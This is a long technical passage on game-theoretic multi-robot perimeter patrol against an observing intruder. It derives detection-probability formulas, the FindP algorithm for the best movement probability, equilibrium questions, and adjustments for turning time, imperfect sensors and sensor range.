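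Testing the program with p = 1 catches both kinds of error. Directional robots facing clockwise then never turn, so each visits only the next t segments. The program should return d − 1 detection probabilities, the first t equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. For the ring example, they are 1, 1, 1 and 0.

### A formula for omnidirectional robots

An omnidirectional robot has no heading, so the chain needs only one state for each distance. It is also possible to do without the chain. Buermann and Zhang (2022), in *Multi-robot adversarial patrolling strategies via lattice paths*, count the walks that lead to a detection and obtain a formula for its probability. They use p for the probability of an anticlockwise step, so q is the probability of a clockwise one. (The 2011 paper has these the other way round, which only swaps p and q in the results.)

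To reach a segment at distance a clockwise, a robot that takes i anticlockwise steps must take a + i clockwise ones, so it arrives after a + 2i steps. Every such walk has the same probability, qᵃ⁺ⁱpⁱ, whatever the order of the steps. The robot's moves after it arrives don't matter, so the only thing left to find is W(a, i), the number of walks that first reach the segment on step a + 2i.

For instance, suppose the segment is next to the robot (a = 1) and the robot takes two wrong steps (i = 2). Let T stand for a step towards the segment and A for a step away. The robot arrives on its fifth step, which has to be a T. The first four steps are two Ts and two As, which have six possible orders: TTAA, TATA, TAAT, ATTA, ATAT and AATT. In the first four orders, the robot reaches the segment before its fifth step. Only ATAT and AATT remain, so W(1, 2) = 2.

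Listing the orders soon becomes impractical, but the reflection principle gives a way to count the bad ones. For each bad order, we swap T and A in every step after the robot first reaches the segment. TTAA becomes TATT, TATA becomes TTAT, TAAT becomes TTTA, and ATTA becomes ATTT. The results are exactly the four orders of three Ts and one A.

The swap can also be reversed. A walk with three Ts and one A ends beyond the segment, so it must have reached the segment at some point, and swapping the steps after that point gives back the bad walk. The number of bad walks is therefore the number of ways to place one A among four steps, which is 4.

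Buermann and Zhang draw these walks on squared paper, with a step to the right for each T and a step up for each A. The attacker's segment becomes a diagonal line, and swapping the steps reflects the rest of the walk in that line. Before its final step, a walk has a − 1 + i steps towards the segment and i away from it. The bad walks correspond to all walks of the same length with only i − 1 steps away. Hence

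W(a, i) = (a − 1 + 2i choose i) − (a − 1 + 2i choose i − 1),

where "n choose r" is the number of ways to pick r things out of n, and is zero if r is negative. For a = 1 and i = 2 this gives 6 − 4 = 2, as before.

The next robot is at distance b = d − a on the other side, and arrives by going anticlockwise. Since only one of the two can arrive in time, the probabilities add up to

D = Σ W(a, i) qᵃ⁺ⁱpⁱ + Σ W(b, i) pᵇ⁺ⁱqⁱ.

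The first sum is over all integers i ≥ 0 with a + 2i ≤ t, and the second is over all integers i ≥ 0 with b + 2i ≤ t. If a robot is too far away to arrive in time, its sum is empty.

Buermann and Zhang derive the formula for one robot on a ring of d segments. That robot can reach the attacker from either side, so the same formula holds for a larger team with d segments per robot. They also remark that detections by different robots are independent. This is not true of robots that move together, but the formula does not rely on it.

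The reflection principle, the counting method used here, is much older than robot patrols. Krattenthaler (2015), in *Lattice Path Enumeration*, describes its use in the ballot problem. Candidate A receives c votes and candidate B receives d, and the task is to find how many orders of counting the votes never put A behind. Désiré André solved this problem without reflection, though many books credit him with the principle. Krattenthaler thinks the principle most likely comes from electrostatics, where physicists replace a conducting surface with a mirror image of the charge in front of it.

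### Running times

Buermann and Zhang compared their formula with FindFunc, the Markov chain method, on a computing cluster, using one processor core for each run. They programmed FindFunc in Python with the symbolic algebra library SymPy. For omnidirectional robots with 50 segments each, FindFunc took an average of 44 hours and 9 minutes across all penetration times, and about 21.5 hours for the shortest. It returned the same polynomials as the formula.

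With the formula, only the search for the best p remains. At 100 segments, the search took 2 minutes 25 seconds on average, ranging from 24 seconds for the shortest penetration time to 7 minutes 27 seconds for the longest. It took about 15 times as long for directional robots, which need a longer formula.

The 44 hours are probably due more to symbolic algebra on large matrices than to the Markov chain itself. The backward calculation described above handles 49 distances and at most 48 steps. If the program stores each polynomial as a list of coefficients, the calculation needs fewer than 250,000 additions and subtractions, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. A designer who already has a working chain therefore does not have to replace it to gain speed.

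The formula also shows how the detection probability depends on distance. Buermann and Zhang use it to prove that the search for the weakest point can ignore many of the segments that only one robot can reach in time. Among the segments that only the robot at one end of the gap can reach, the farthest always has the lowest detection probability, so the others cannot be the weakest point. This also follows from the first step of the 2011 proof, since a single robot's chance of arriving never rises with distance.

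The saving shrinks as the penetration time t grows, because 2t − d + 3 polynomials are left to consider. With d = 100 segments per robot and t = 50 steps, only 3 of the 99 polynomials remain, which helps to explain the 24 seconds. With t = 98 steps, all 99 remain.

### The four functions of the ring example

In the ring example, d is 5 and t is 3. Segment 2 is one step clockwise from the robot in segment 1 and four steps from the next robot, which cannot reach it in time. The formula gives W(1, 0) = 1 walk of one step and W(1, 1) = 1 walk of three steps, so the detection probability is q + pq². Segment 3 is two steps from one robot and three from the other. Neither has time for a wrong step, so the detection probability is q² + p³. Segments 4 and 5 are the mirror images of segments 3 and 2, with p and q swapped:

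| Segment | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | q + pq² |
| 3 | q² + p³ |
| 4 | p² + q³ |
| 5 | p + qp² |

The case is small enough to check by hand. In three steps the robots have only eight possible walks. With C for a clockwise step and A for an anticlockwise one, these are the empty segments that a robot visits on each of them:

| Walk | Probability | Segments visited |
|---|---|---|
| CCC | q³ | 2, 3, 4 |
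| CCA | pq² | 2, 3 |
| CAC | pq² | 2 |
| CAA | p²q | 2, 5 |
| ACC | pq² | 2, 5 |
| ACA | p²q | 5 |
| AAC | p²q | 4, 5 |
| AAA | p³ | 3, 4, 5 |

On the walk CAA, for example, the robot that started in segment 1 moves to segment 2, returns to segment 1, and then leaves this stretch of the perimeter. At that moment the next robot enters segment 5 from the other side.

The detection probability in a segment is the sum of the probabilities of the walks that visit it. Robots visit segment 3 on the walks CCC, CCA and AAA, which gives q³ + pq² + p³. Since q + p = 1, this simplifies to q² + p³. Segment 2 appears in the first five rows. The four walks that begin with C have a total probability of q, and ACC adds pq², which gives q + pq².

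With p = 0 and p = 1, the functions also agree with the earlier table for robots that always go clockwise or always anticlockwise.

With p = 1/2, all eight walks are equally likely, and the robots visit each of segments 2 and 5 on five of them and each of segments 3 and 4 on three. The attacker will choose segment 3 or 4, where the detection probability is 3/8. If the robots instead step anticlockwise with probability 0.9, the detection probability rises to 0.739 in segment 3 and 0.811 in segment 4. It is only 0.109 in segment 2, so a full-knowledge attacker will attack there.

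## Finding the movement probability that best protects the weakest point

So far the ring example has shown the guarantee for only a few values of p. Agmon and colleagues found that only a limited number of values can be the best, so a designer does not have to try every one.

### The lower envelope

Suppose we plot the detection probability of each empty segment as a curve against p, for p from 0 to 1. The lower envelope follows the lowest curve at each p. Its height is the detection probability that the patrol guarantees at that p, so the designer wants the p where the envelope is highest.

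The ring example has four curves. These are the functions from the previous section, multiplied out, where p is the probability of an anticlockwise step:

| Segment | Detection probability | Weakest segment when p is between |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 − 2p² + p³ | 2/3 and 1 |
| 3 | 1 − 2p + p² + p³ | 1/2 and 2/3 |
| 4 | 1 − 3p + 4p² − p³ | 1/3 and 1/2 |
| 5 | p + p² − p³ | 0 and 1/3 |

The envelope starts at 0 and climbs along the curve for segment 5 until it reaches 11/27 (about 0.407) at p = 1/3. It then follows the curve for segment 4 down to 0.369 and back up to 3/8 at p = 1/2. The right half is the mirror image of the left, so there are three peaks, and the middle one is the lowest.

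Because of this shape, a careless search can miss the best p. One that starts at p = 1/2 and changes p in small steps for as long as the guarantee improves will stop immediately, because a small change in either direction makes the guarantee worse.

### Why the best point is a crossing or a local maximum

The highest point of the envelope is either where two curves meet or at a local maximum of a single curve. The first step of the proof is to show that this point lies strictly between p = 0 and p = 1. The guarantee is zero at both ends. Omnidirectional robots always go the same way round and miss a segment. Directional robots miss a segment if they never turn, and never leave their own segments if they turn at every step. If the penetration time is in the useful range, the guarantee is positive for any p in between, because the robots have some chance of reaching every segment in time.

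If two or more curves are lowest at the best value of p, they meet there. If only one curve is lowest, the others stay above it for all nearby values of p because the curves are continuous. The envelope near the best p is then just this one curve, so the curve must have a local maximum there.

A value of p can meet both conditions in the 2011 lemma without being the best, although the lemma is worded as if meeting them were enough. The conditions are that no curve is lower at that point and that the point is a crossing or a local maximum. In the ring example, p = 1/2 meets both, since the curves for segments 3 and 4 cross there and no curve is lower, but p = 1/3 is better. The best p always meets the conditions, so the designer can find it by comparing the points that do.

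### The best patrol for the ring example

The curves for segments 4 and 5 cross where

1 − 3p + 4p² − p³ = p + p² − p³.

The cubic terms cancel, leaving 3p² − 4p + 1 = 0, or (3p − 1)(p − 1) = 0. The only solution strictly between 0 and 1 is p = 1/3. Each of the other pairs also crosses exactly once in this range:

| Segments | Crossing at p = | Height of the crossing | Guarantee at this p |
|---|---|---|---|
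| 4 and 5 | 1/3 | 0.407 | 0.407 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.366 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| 3 and 4 | 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 2 and 5 | 1/2 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.634 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 0.407 | 0.407 |

There are no local maxima to add, because the curve for segment 5 only rises, the curve for segment 2 only falls, and the other two fall and then rise. The best guarantee is therefore 11/27, at p = 1/3 or p = 2/3. The robots should step twice as often in one direction as in the other, and it doesn't matter which direction is more frequent.

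With p = 1/2, the robots spend too much time close to their starting points and neglect the two middle segments. A preference for one direction makes long runs more likely. With p = 1/3, for example, the chance of three clockwise steps in a row is 8/27, compared with 1/8 for p = 1/2. Agmon and colleagues give the same explanation for a larger case with a gap of 16 segments and a penetration time of 12 steps, where the best probabilities for the two directions are 0.707 and 0.293.

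A strong preference for one direction helps only when attacks take long enough. Buermann and Zhang computed the best p for omnidirectional robots with 34 segments each and found it was close to 1/2 for all but the four longest penetration times in the useful range. In the ring example, three steps is the longest useful time. If each robot has six segments instead of five and the attack still takes three steps, p = 1/2 is best. The segments two steps from a robot then have detection probabilities of (1 − p)² and p², and the smaller of these is largest, at 1/4, when p = 1/2.

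### The FindP algorithm

Agmon and colleagues turn the proof into an algorithm called FindP:

1. Compute the detection function of every empty segment.
2. Find the local maxima of each function between 0 and 1.
3. Find the crossings of each pair of functions by looking for the roots of their difference.
4. Discard every candidate at which some other function is lower. This is the dominance check.
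5. Return the highest remaining candidate.

The printed pseudocode compares each new crossing with the local maximum of one of the two curves instead of with the best candidate so far, so a later candidate can replace a better one. A program that ignores the missing local maxima happens to finish at p = 1/3 if it takes the ring's segments in numerical order, but finishes at p = 1/2 if it takes them in the order 2, 5, 4, 3. The pseudocode also computes only one crossing for each pair and returns the last local maximum instead of the best p. Buermann and Zhang's version returns the correct variable but keeps the same comparison.

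It is simpler to skip the dominance check, compute the guarantee at every candidate and keep the largest. Candidates above the envelope don't make the result wrong, because the program records the smallest detection probability at that p, which is a guarantee the robots can achieve. The last column of the table above lists these guarantees.

If the robots in the ring example are directional, segments 3 and 4 both have a detection probability of p². The difference between the two functions is zero everywhere, so a root-finder may return an error or an endless list of crossings. The program should remove duplicate functions before looking for crossings.

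### How long the search takes

The running time depends on d = N/k, the number of segments per robot. There are fewer than d² pairs of curves, and Agmon and colleagues allow t² operations to find the crossings of one pair. Since t is less than d, this gives at most about d⁴ operations, which they write as O((N/k)⁴). They count only O(d³) operations for computing the detection functions.

The paper gives the running time of the dominance check as d²t, which is too low. Each pair of curves can cross up to t times, because the difference between two polynomials of degree t can have t roots. That allows up to about d²t/2 crossings, and the program has to compare each one with about d curves, for a total of about d³t/2 comparisons. With 100 segments per robot and a penetration time of 98 steps, there are 4,851 pairs of curves, up to 475,398 crossings and about 47 million comparisons.

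The total is still O(d⁴) if evaluating a curve at a point counts as one operation. But evaluating a polynomial of degree t takes about t multiplications, and counting these raises the bound to d³t², or O(d⁵). The 2008 paper by Agmon and colleagues gives O(d³) for the whole algorithm, which would be right if each pair of curves crossed only once and finding the crossing took one operation. All these bounds are polynomial, so the main result holds with any of them.

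Lecture slides by Goodrich describe a divide-and-conquer method that avoids testing every pair. It builds the lower envelope of each half of the curves, then merges the two from left to right. This works especially well if each pair crosses only once, because a curve that has left the envelope can't come back. The envelope then has at most one piece per curve, as in the ring example. Buermann and Zhang noticed that the crossings on larger rings also seem to follow a regular order, and suggest using this order to shorten the search, but they have not proved that it holds.

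### What "polynomial time" means here

The running time is polynomial in the number of segments, but not in the number of digits needed to write that number. With 100 segments per robot, d⁴ is 100 million, and with 1,000 it is a trillion, so one more digit makes the bound 10,000 times larger. If the input is just the numbers N, k and t, the algorithm is called pseudo-polynomial.

In practice this is rarely a problem, because somebody has to survey the perimeter and the description lists each segment, so the length of the input grows with N. A large perimeter doesn't by itself make the problem hard either. A fence with 1,000 segments and 200 robots has five segments per robot, and if the penetration time is three steps, it is the same problem as the ring example. Shorter time steps take more computation, because halving the step doubles both d and t.

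The algorithm also does not usually give an exact value of p. The equations in the ring example were easy to solve, but Buermann and Zhang point out that polynomials of high degree have no general algebraic solution. They used numerical root-finding, which gives p to a chosen number of decimal places.

A small error in p lowers the guarantee only slightly. Suppose the robots use a random number between 0 and 1 for each move, and step anticlockwise if it is less than p. Two teams that use the same random numbers, but whose values of p differ by δ, move differently only if a random number falls between the two values. The chance of this within t steps is at most tδ, so no detection probability can differ by more than tδ. In the ring example, rounding p from 1/3 to 0.33 lowers the guarantee from 0.407 to 0.403, which is less than the maximum possible drop of 0.01.

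A designer can also use this bound to check a claim that some p is optimal without finding any roots. In the ring example, if the designer computes the guarantee at 1,500 evenly spaced values of p, no p between them can beat the best of them by more than 0.001. For a penetration time of 98 steps, the same accuracy takes about 49,000 values. Each further decimal place takes ten times as many values, whereas a root-finder that repeatedly halves an interval needs only three or four more halvings.

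For long attacks, the program should calculate the detection probabilities directly from the Markov chain or from a formula without large cancellations. Multiplying out (1 − p)⁹⁸ gives coefficients of up to 29 digits with alternating signs, but ordinary floating-point numbers keep only about 16 digits, so the rounding errors can be larger than the probabilities.

### Segments that the search can ignore

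For omnidirectional robots, Buermann and Zhang's theorem about the farthest segments can remove many curves before the search starts. The program needs only the curves for segments d − t through t + 2. In the ring example these are segments 2 to 5, so no curves are removed.

For short attacks the theorem can reduce a large problem to a few lines of algebra. With 100 segments per robot and a penetration time of 50 steps, the three that remain are segments 50, 51 and 52. The robots have no time for a wrong step on the way to any of them, so the detection probabilities are

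(1 − p)⁴⁹, (1 − p)⁵⁰ + p⁵⁰ and p⁴⁹.

All three curves meet at p = 1/2. For any other p, either the first or the last falls below this shared value, so p = 1/2 is best. The guaranteed probability of detection is then 1/2⁴⁹, or about one in 563 trillion. Agmon and colleagues prove that the best guarantee is always greater than zero, but it may be too small to be useful when attacks are short compared with the distance between robots.

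### Results for an attack of eight steps

Agmon and colleagues ran FindP for directional robots that need one step to turn and got the guarantees mentioned earlier, 0.423 with nine empty segments between neighbouring robots and 0.05 with fifteen.

The case with fifteen segments can be solved by hand. The robots start facing clockwise and go straight on with probability p. The robot at the anticlockwise end can reach the first eight segments, while the robot at the other end must turn first and can reach the last seven. No segment is within reach of both. The weakest segment in each group is again the farthest from its robot, with detection probabilities of p⁸ for the eighth segment and (1 − p)p⁷ for the ninth. The two curves cross at p = 1/2, where the minimum detection probability is only 1/256. This minimum is highest at p = 7/8, the local maximum of the second curve, where it reaches 0.049.

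With nine empty segments, the best p is about 0.78, where the curves for the seventh and ninth segments cross. Their height there, calculated from the transition table in the previous section, is 0.421, slightly less than the published 0.423.

In another set of runs, the gap was 16 segments long and the penetration time ranged from 9 to 15 steps. The guarantee rose with the penetration time, and the best p was above 0.8 throughout. Since the robots mostly went straight, the robot at the anticlockwise end covered more than half the gap, so the weakest segment was past the middle.

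### Is the best patrol an equilibrium?

Agmon and colleagues' description of their solution as an equilibrium is wrong for robots that can move as they like. But it might still hold if the robots may only choose a different p, and the ring example allows us to test this:

| Patrol | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Segment 4 | Segment 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1/3 | 22/27 | 13/27 | 11/27 | 11/27 |
| p = 2/3 | 11/27 | 11/27 | 13/27 | 22/27 |

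If the robots use p = 1/3, the attacker's best targets are segments 4 and 5. If the attacker goes to either one, or chooses between them at random, the robots should switch to p = 2/3, which raises the detection probability to 13/27 in segment 4 and 22/27 in segment 5. The attacker would then prefer segments 2 and 3, and the robots would want to switch back. So neither value of p is part of a Nash equilibrium.

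Both are still optimal as commitments. An attacker who sees the robots change p can change targets too, so the robots gain nothing by switching. The patrol's guarantee of 11/27 doesn't depend on the equilibrium claim.

In other cases the claim is true. With fifteen empty segments and an attack that takes eight steps, the attacker chooses the ninth segment, where the detection probability is (1 − p)p⁷. The robots use p = 7/8, which maximizes this probability. Neither side can gain by changing its choice if the robots are limited to patrols with a single p.

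### Averaging two patrols

In the minimax theorem, both sides can mix their strategies freely, so the possible results form a convex set, which contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. The results of patrols with a single p do not form a convex set. Suppose the robots in the ring example toss a coin once, use p = 1/3 on heads and p = 2/3 on tails, and keep to that value. Before anybody has seen them move, the detection probabilities are the averages of the two rows above: 11/18 in segments 2 and 5, and 4/9 in segments 3 and 4.

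No single p gives these four numbers. Segments 2 and 5 have equal detection probabilities only at p = 1/2, where the four values are 5/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 5/8. The robots would also get these values by tossing the coin again before every step, because the average of 1/3 and 2/3 is 1/2. Tossing once gives a minimum of 4/9, which is higher than 11/27, while tossing at every step gives only 3/8. But as with the secret coin, the 4/9 is not guaranteed against an attacker who watches the robots first.

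*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that any two-player zero-sum game, whatever strategies the players may use, has a Nash equilibrium exactly when the maximin and the minimax are equal. For the ring example, the maximin is 11/27. To find the minimax, suppose the attacker does not know p and enters segments 2 and 5 with probability 5/12 each, and segments 3 and 4 with probability 1/12 each. The terms with p then cancel, so the robots catch the attacker with probability 7/12 for every p.

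The attacker can't do better than this. If the robots secretly choose p = 1/2 with probability 2/3, and p = 0 and p = 1 with probability 1/6 each, the detection probability is 7/12 in every segment. Against any attack strategy, at least one of these three values of p must therefore give a detection probability of 7/12 or more. Since the minimax is 7/12, or about 0.583, and the maximin is about 0.407, the ring example has no Nash equilibrium in which the robots use a single p.

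In the gate game, the attacker's mixed strategy proved that the guard could not guarantee more than 1/3. But in the ring example, the best bound of this kind is 7/12, which leaves open whether a single p could guarantee 0.5. To show that 11/27 is the best possible, the designer has to check the crossings and local maxima or search a fine grid.

### Forgetful players and the value of a single parameter

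Game theorists would describe the robots as players with imperfect recall, because they choose each move without using what they knew before. By Kuhn's theorem, if players remember everything, drawing a whole plan at random is equivalent to randomising separately at each decision. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies (2025)* notes that this equivalence no longer holds with imperfect recall. The single coin toss and the repeated coin tosses above illustrate the difference.

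Tewolde and colleagues illustrate this with a penalty kick. The shooter picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again just before kicking. The kick fails unless the two choices match. The game has no Nash equilibrium if the shooter has to randomise separately each time, but it does have one if a single coin toss can settle both choices.

Forgetting can also make the best strategy hard to compute. In *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020) show that any polynomial is the expected payoff of some one-player game of this kind. In their smallest example, the player has to choose a at the first decision and b at the second, but cannot tell the two decisions apart. Always choosing the same action fails, while choosing a with probability x each time succeeds with probability x(1 − x), which is at most 1/4.

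Finding the maximum is easy because a uniform memoryless patrol on a perimeter has only one variable, p, however many segments there are. Adding segments adds curves and raises their degree, but FindP still searches only the values of p from 0 to 1. If the designer chooses a separate probability for each place or for each sequence of recent moves, each one adds a variable. Comparing the crossings of pairs of curves then no longer solves the problem, which is NP-hard in general with many variables.

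## Adjusting for turning, sensor errors and sensor range

Real robots need time to turn around, sometimes miss an intruder, and may see beyond their own segment. Agmon and colleagues handle each of these by changing the Markov chain that gives the detection probabilities. The chain still produces one polynomial in p for each empty segment, so FindP or a fine grid can find the best p.

### Three ways of moving

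Agmon and colleagues described three movement models in 2008, one for omnidirectional robots and two for directional robots. The directional models differ in how long a robot takes to reverse. In one, it turns around and drives back one segment in the same step. In the other, which is the model assumed so far, turning around takes the whole step, so the robot stays in its current segment.

If the attacker's segment is a steps clockwise from a robot, and any heading is clockwise, the transitions are:

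| Movement | Next state with probability p | Next state with probability 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| Omnidirectional | Distance a + 1 | Distance a − 1 |
| Free reversal | Distance a − 1, facing clockwise | Distance a + 1, facing anticlockwise |
| One-step turn | Distance a − 1, facing clockwise | Distance a, facing anticlockwise |

The last two rows are mirrored for robots facing anticlockwise. As before, any move that brings a robot into the attacker's segment leads to the detected state.

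Under free reversal, the robots in the ring example still have the same eight three-step walks, but with different probabilities. The walk CAA, one step clockwise and two anticlockwise, now consists of a straight step, a reversal and another straight step, so its probability is p²q, where q = 1 − p. The middle column below gives the total probability of the walks that visit each segment.

| Segment | Omnidirectional | Free reversal | One-step turn |
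|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | q + pq² | p + pq² | p + pq² |
| 3 | q² + p³ | p² + p²q | p² |
| 4 | p² + q³ | p³ + pq | p² |
| 5 | p + p²q | q + p²q | pq |
| Best guarantee | 11/27, at p = 1/3 or 2/3 | 1/2, at p ≈ 0.648 | 1/4, at p = 1/2 |

With free reversal, the probabilities for segments 4 and 5 add up to 1 for every p, so the smaller one cannot exceed 1/2. Both equal 1/2 at p ≈ 0.648, where segments 2 and 3 are safer.

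When a turn takes one step, segment 5 is the problem because the robot next to it has only three steps, so it must turn immediately and then step forward. The probability of this is pq, which is at most 1/4.

So a heading raises the guarantee from 0.407 to 0.5 if turning is free, but a one-step turn lowers it to 0.25.

### Robots with and without a heading on larger rings

In 2008 Agmon and colleagues also compared the three models with 16 empty segments between neighbouring robots and a 12-step attack. They reported a best p of 0.822 for free reversal, 0.817 for a one-step turn and 0.707 for omnidirectional robots. With these values, the transitions above give guarantees of about 0.326, 0.246 and 0.023.

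The omnidirectional value, 0.707, is not the best. Two curves cross there on the lower envelope, but the crossing is one of the envelope's lower peaks. A fair coin guarantees 0.029, which is still less than an eighth of what robots with a one-step turn achieve.

Buermann and Zhang found the same pattern in a much larger set of cases, where directional robots took one step to turn. Omnidirectional robots reached at most 0.235 with ten segments each and stayed below 0.1 with 28. Directional robots did best with 20 segments each, reaching 0.457. Even with 80 segments each, they reached 0.444 for the longest useful penetration time and at least 0.18 for half of the useful times.

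The directional figures are probably a little too low, because Buermann and Zhang's printed formula for directional robots leaves out some walks. For segment 2 of the ring example, it gives p instead of p + pq² because it omits the walk in which the robot turns twice and then steps forward. For 20 segments and an attack of 18 steps, the Markov chain gives about 0.474 at p = 0.88.

Directional robots do better on large rings because they cover more ground. A robot that tosses a fair coin at every step is typically about ten segments from its starting point after 100 steps. A directional robot with p = 0.9 drives nine segments on average between turns. An omnidirectional robot can also cover ground if it is more likely to move one way than the other, but then it is less likely to reach the segments just behind it, because every step towards them is in the less likely direction. When a directional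 robot turns round, the new direction becomes the more likely one, as Buermann and Zhang point out.

On a small ring there is little ground to cover, and the time lost in turning matters more. In the ring example, one turn takes up a third of the attack. The balance changes at seven segments per robot, if the attack takes the longest time for which random turns are useful:

| Segments per robot | Penetration time | Omnidirectional | One-step turn |
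|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.407 | 0.250 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.367 | 0.346 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.320 | 0.334 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.235 | 0.421 |

These results don't justify buying robots that can't reverse. Agmon and colleagues give a robot on rails as an example of omnidirectional movement, while Oshrat, Agmon and Kraus (2020), in *Adversarial Fence Patrolling*, call free reversal realistic for rail-mounted robots. Both are right, because the same robot can follow either rule. It only has to remember the direction of its last step. In the ring example, this alone raises its guarantee from 11/27 to 1/2.

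### Turns that take longer

If a turn takes τ steps, the chain needs τ − 1 extra states for each distance and each direction of turning. A robot that starts to turn passes through these states in order with probability 1. The number of states grows roughly in proportion to τ, so the calculation remains polynomial.

Longer turns also narrow the range of penetration times for which random turns help, because they raise the lower limit, (d − 1 + τ)/2. With 30 segments per robot, this limit rises from 15 steps for a one-step turn to 20 for a ten-step turn.

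Within this range, Buermann and Zhang found that the turning time made little difference. With 30 segments per robot, it changed the guarantee by at most 0.023 and the best p by at most about 0.024. A much longer turn can lower the guarantee substantially. If a turn takes 27 steps and the attack takes 28, a robot can only reach the segment behind it by turning at once and then stepping forward. The detection probability there is pq, which is at most 1/4, whereas robots with a one-step turn guarantee about 0.49. A designer with slow-turning robots should run the chain for the actual turning time.

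### Sensors that sometimes miss

The model so far assumes that a robot always detects an attacker in its own segment. In *Multi-Robot Fence Patrol in Adversarial Domains*, Agmon, Kraus and Kaminka first replaced this assumption with a probability c of detection on each visit. If c is less than 1, a second visit may detect an attacker that the first missed, so the chain must continue past the first visit.

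The 2011 version for a perimeter therefore adds two states, one for each heading, in which a robot is in the attacker's segment but has not yet found the attacker. From either state, the chain moves to "detected" with probability c. The robot misses the attacker and goes straight with probability (1 − c)p, or misses the attacker and turns with probability (1 − c)(1 − p). If it goes straight, the attacker is then one step behind it and d − 1 steps ahead of the robot that follows.

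The robot looks only after it arrives, so the program must run this chain for t + 1 steps to include the look after the last move. The basic chain counts an arrival as a detection, so it needs only t steps. Running the basic chain for t + 1 steps would give the robots an extra move and overstate the guarantee.

Suppose the omnidirectional robots in the ring example find an attacker with probability 0.8 on each visit. Two visits then succeed with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. The robots enter segment 2 twice on the walks CCA and CAC, and once on CCC, CAA and ACC, so the detection probability there is

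0.8(q³ + p²q + pq²) + 0.96 × 2pq² = 0.8q + 1.12pq².

Segment 5 is the mirror image, with a probability of 0.8p + 1.12p²q. No walk is long enough to visit segment 3 or 4 twice, so their probabilities are 0.8 times the old ones. The curves for segments 4 and 5 now cross at p ≈ 0.32, and the guarantee is about 0.33.

This is slightly more than 0.8 × 11/27 = 0.326, the guarantee if only the first visit counted. For any p, the guarantee with imperfect sensors is at least c times the guarantee with perfect ones, because the first visit alone contributes that much. It can't exceed the guarantee with perfect sensors. These two bounds give a quick check in other cases.

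With imperfect sensors, robots on a fixed circuit that pass every segment once during an attack no longer catch every attacker. If each pass detects an attacker with probability c = 0.8, they catch 80% of attackers, or 96% if the attack lasts long enough for two passes.

Equal spacing is still best, according to the 2011 proof. A robot on its way to a distant segment reaches the nearer ones first, so it has more time left to visit them again. The chance of a first, second or third visit therefore never rises with distance, and the earlier argument about the longest gap still applies.

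Agmon and colleagues also write the detection probability as a formula. If w₁ is the probability of a first visit and w₂ that of a second, the formula starts with

cw₁ + (1 − c)w₁ × cw₂.

This is correct only if w₂ is the probability of a second visit given a first. The procedure in the 2008 fence paper instead computes the overall probability of two visits, so the formula counts the first visit twice. For segment 2 of the ring example with p = 1/3, it gives 0.691 instead of 0.699. The error is on the safe side because it understates the probability of detection.

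### Seeing further ahead

A robot's camera may cover more than the robot's own segment. In *Uncertainties in Adversarial Patrol* (2009), Agmon, Kraus and Kaminka let each robot see L segments beyond its own in the direction it is facing. They reject the simpler option of making each segment as long as the field of view, because it would also lengthen the time steps.

In the chain, every state in which the attacker is at most L segments ahead of a robot now leads to "detected" with probability 1. While turning, a robot sees only its own segment. The chain must also run for t + 1 steps, because the robot might not see the attacker until after its last move.

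Longer sight lets the robots deal with faster attackers. Within t steps, the robot facing the gap can check t + L segments, and the robot at the other end, which must turn first, can check t − τ + L. The useful range of penetration times becomes

(d − 1 + τ)/2 − L ≤ t ≤ d − 2 − L.

The 2011 limits are the same if their d is the number of empty segments. The 2009 paper adds the whole turning time, rather than half, to the lower limit. Its upper limit is one step higher, at a value where a fixed circuit already catches everybody.

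In the ring example with a one-step turn, seeing one segment ahead makes random turns unnecessary. After three steps clockwise, a robot is in segment 4 and can see segment 5, so the fixed circuit catches every attacker. Random turns are now useful against two-step attacks, for which the guarantee was previously zero.

For this faster attack, the attacker avoids segment 2 because it is already in view. The robots find an attacker in segment 3 only if they go straight at the first step, which has probability p. For segment 4, they must go straight at the second step, whether or not they turned at the first, so the probability is again p. For segment 5, they must turn at the first step, which has probability q. The best choice is p = 1/2, and the guarantee rises from zero to 1/2.

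### Sight that weakens with distance

Most sensors become less reliable with distance. Agmon and colleagues model this with detection probabilities v₀ ≥ v₁ ≥ … ≥ v_L, where v₀ applies to the robot's own segment and vₑ to the segment e steps ahead. When the attacker is e segments ahead, the chain moves to the "detected" state with probability vₑ. Otherwise, the robot misses the attacker and makes its usual random move.

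Take the two-step attack again, with robots that always find an attacker in their own segment but notice one in the next segment only half the time:

| Segment | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | p(1 + p)/2 |
| 4 | p/2 |
| 5 | q(1 + p)/2 |

To detect an attacker in segment 5, for example, the robots must first turn. They then see the attacker with probability 1/2, and if they don't, they drive into the segment on the second step with probability p. Segment 4 is too far to reach, so they get only one look at it, from the next segment.

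The curves for segments 4 and 5 cross where p = 1 − p², which gives p ≈ 0.618 and a guarantee of 0.309. The robots should go straight on more often than they would with perfect sight of the next segment, because segment 4 is now harder to protect.

Basilico and colleagues describe sensing in a similar way for maps of any shape, with a detection probability for each pair of patroller and intruder locations. This works for a sensor that looks in all directions, but for a forward-facing camera the state also has to include the patroller's heading.

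### Errors that make the guarantee too high

A designer who ignores a physical limit usually computes a guarantee that the robots can't meet. If the robots in the ring example need a step to turn but the designer assumes free reversal, the program returns p = 0.648 and a guaranteed detection probability of 1/2. The actual detection probability in segment 5 is 0.648 × 0.352, or about 0.23. Switching to p = 1/2 would raise the guarantee to 0.25, but no value of p can guarantee 1/2.

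When a turn takes two or more steps, the guarantee also depends on when the attack may begin. The 2011 calculation assumes that the robots are ready to move, but an attacker who sees them start a turn knows that they will stay in place until they finish it. Suppose there are 30 segments per robot, a turn takes ten steps and the attack takes 28. An attacker who strikes one step into a turn has nine steps in which no robot moves. In the remaining 19 steps, the robot facing the gap can reach 19 segments, and the robot at the other end can turn and reach nine. One of the 29 empty segments is out of reach, so the guaranteed detection probability is zero. The designer should therefore also compute the detection probabilities from every turning state and include them in the minimum.

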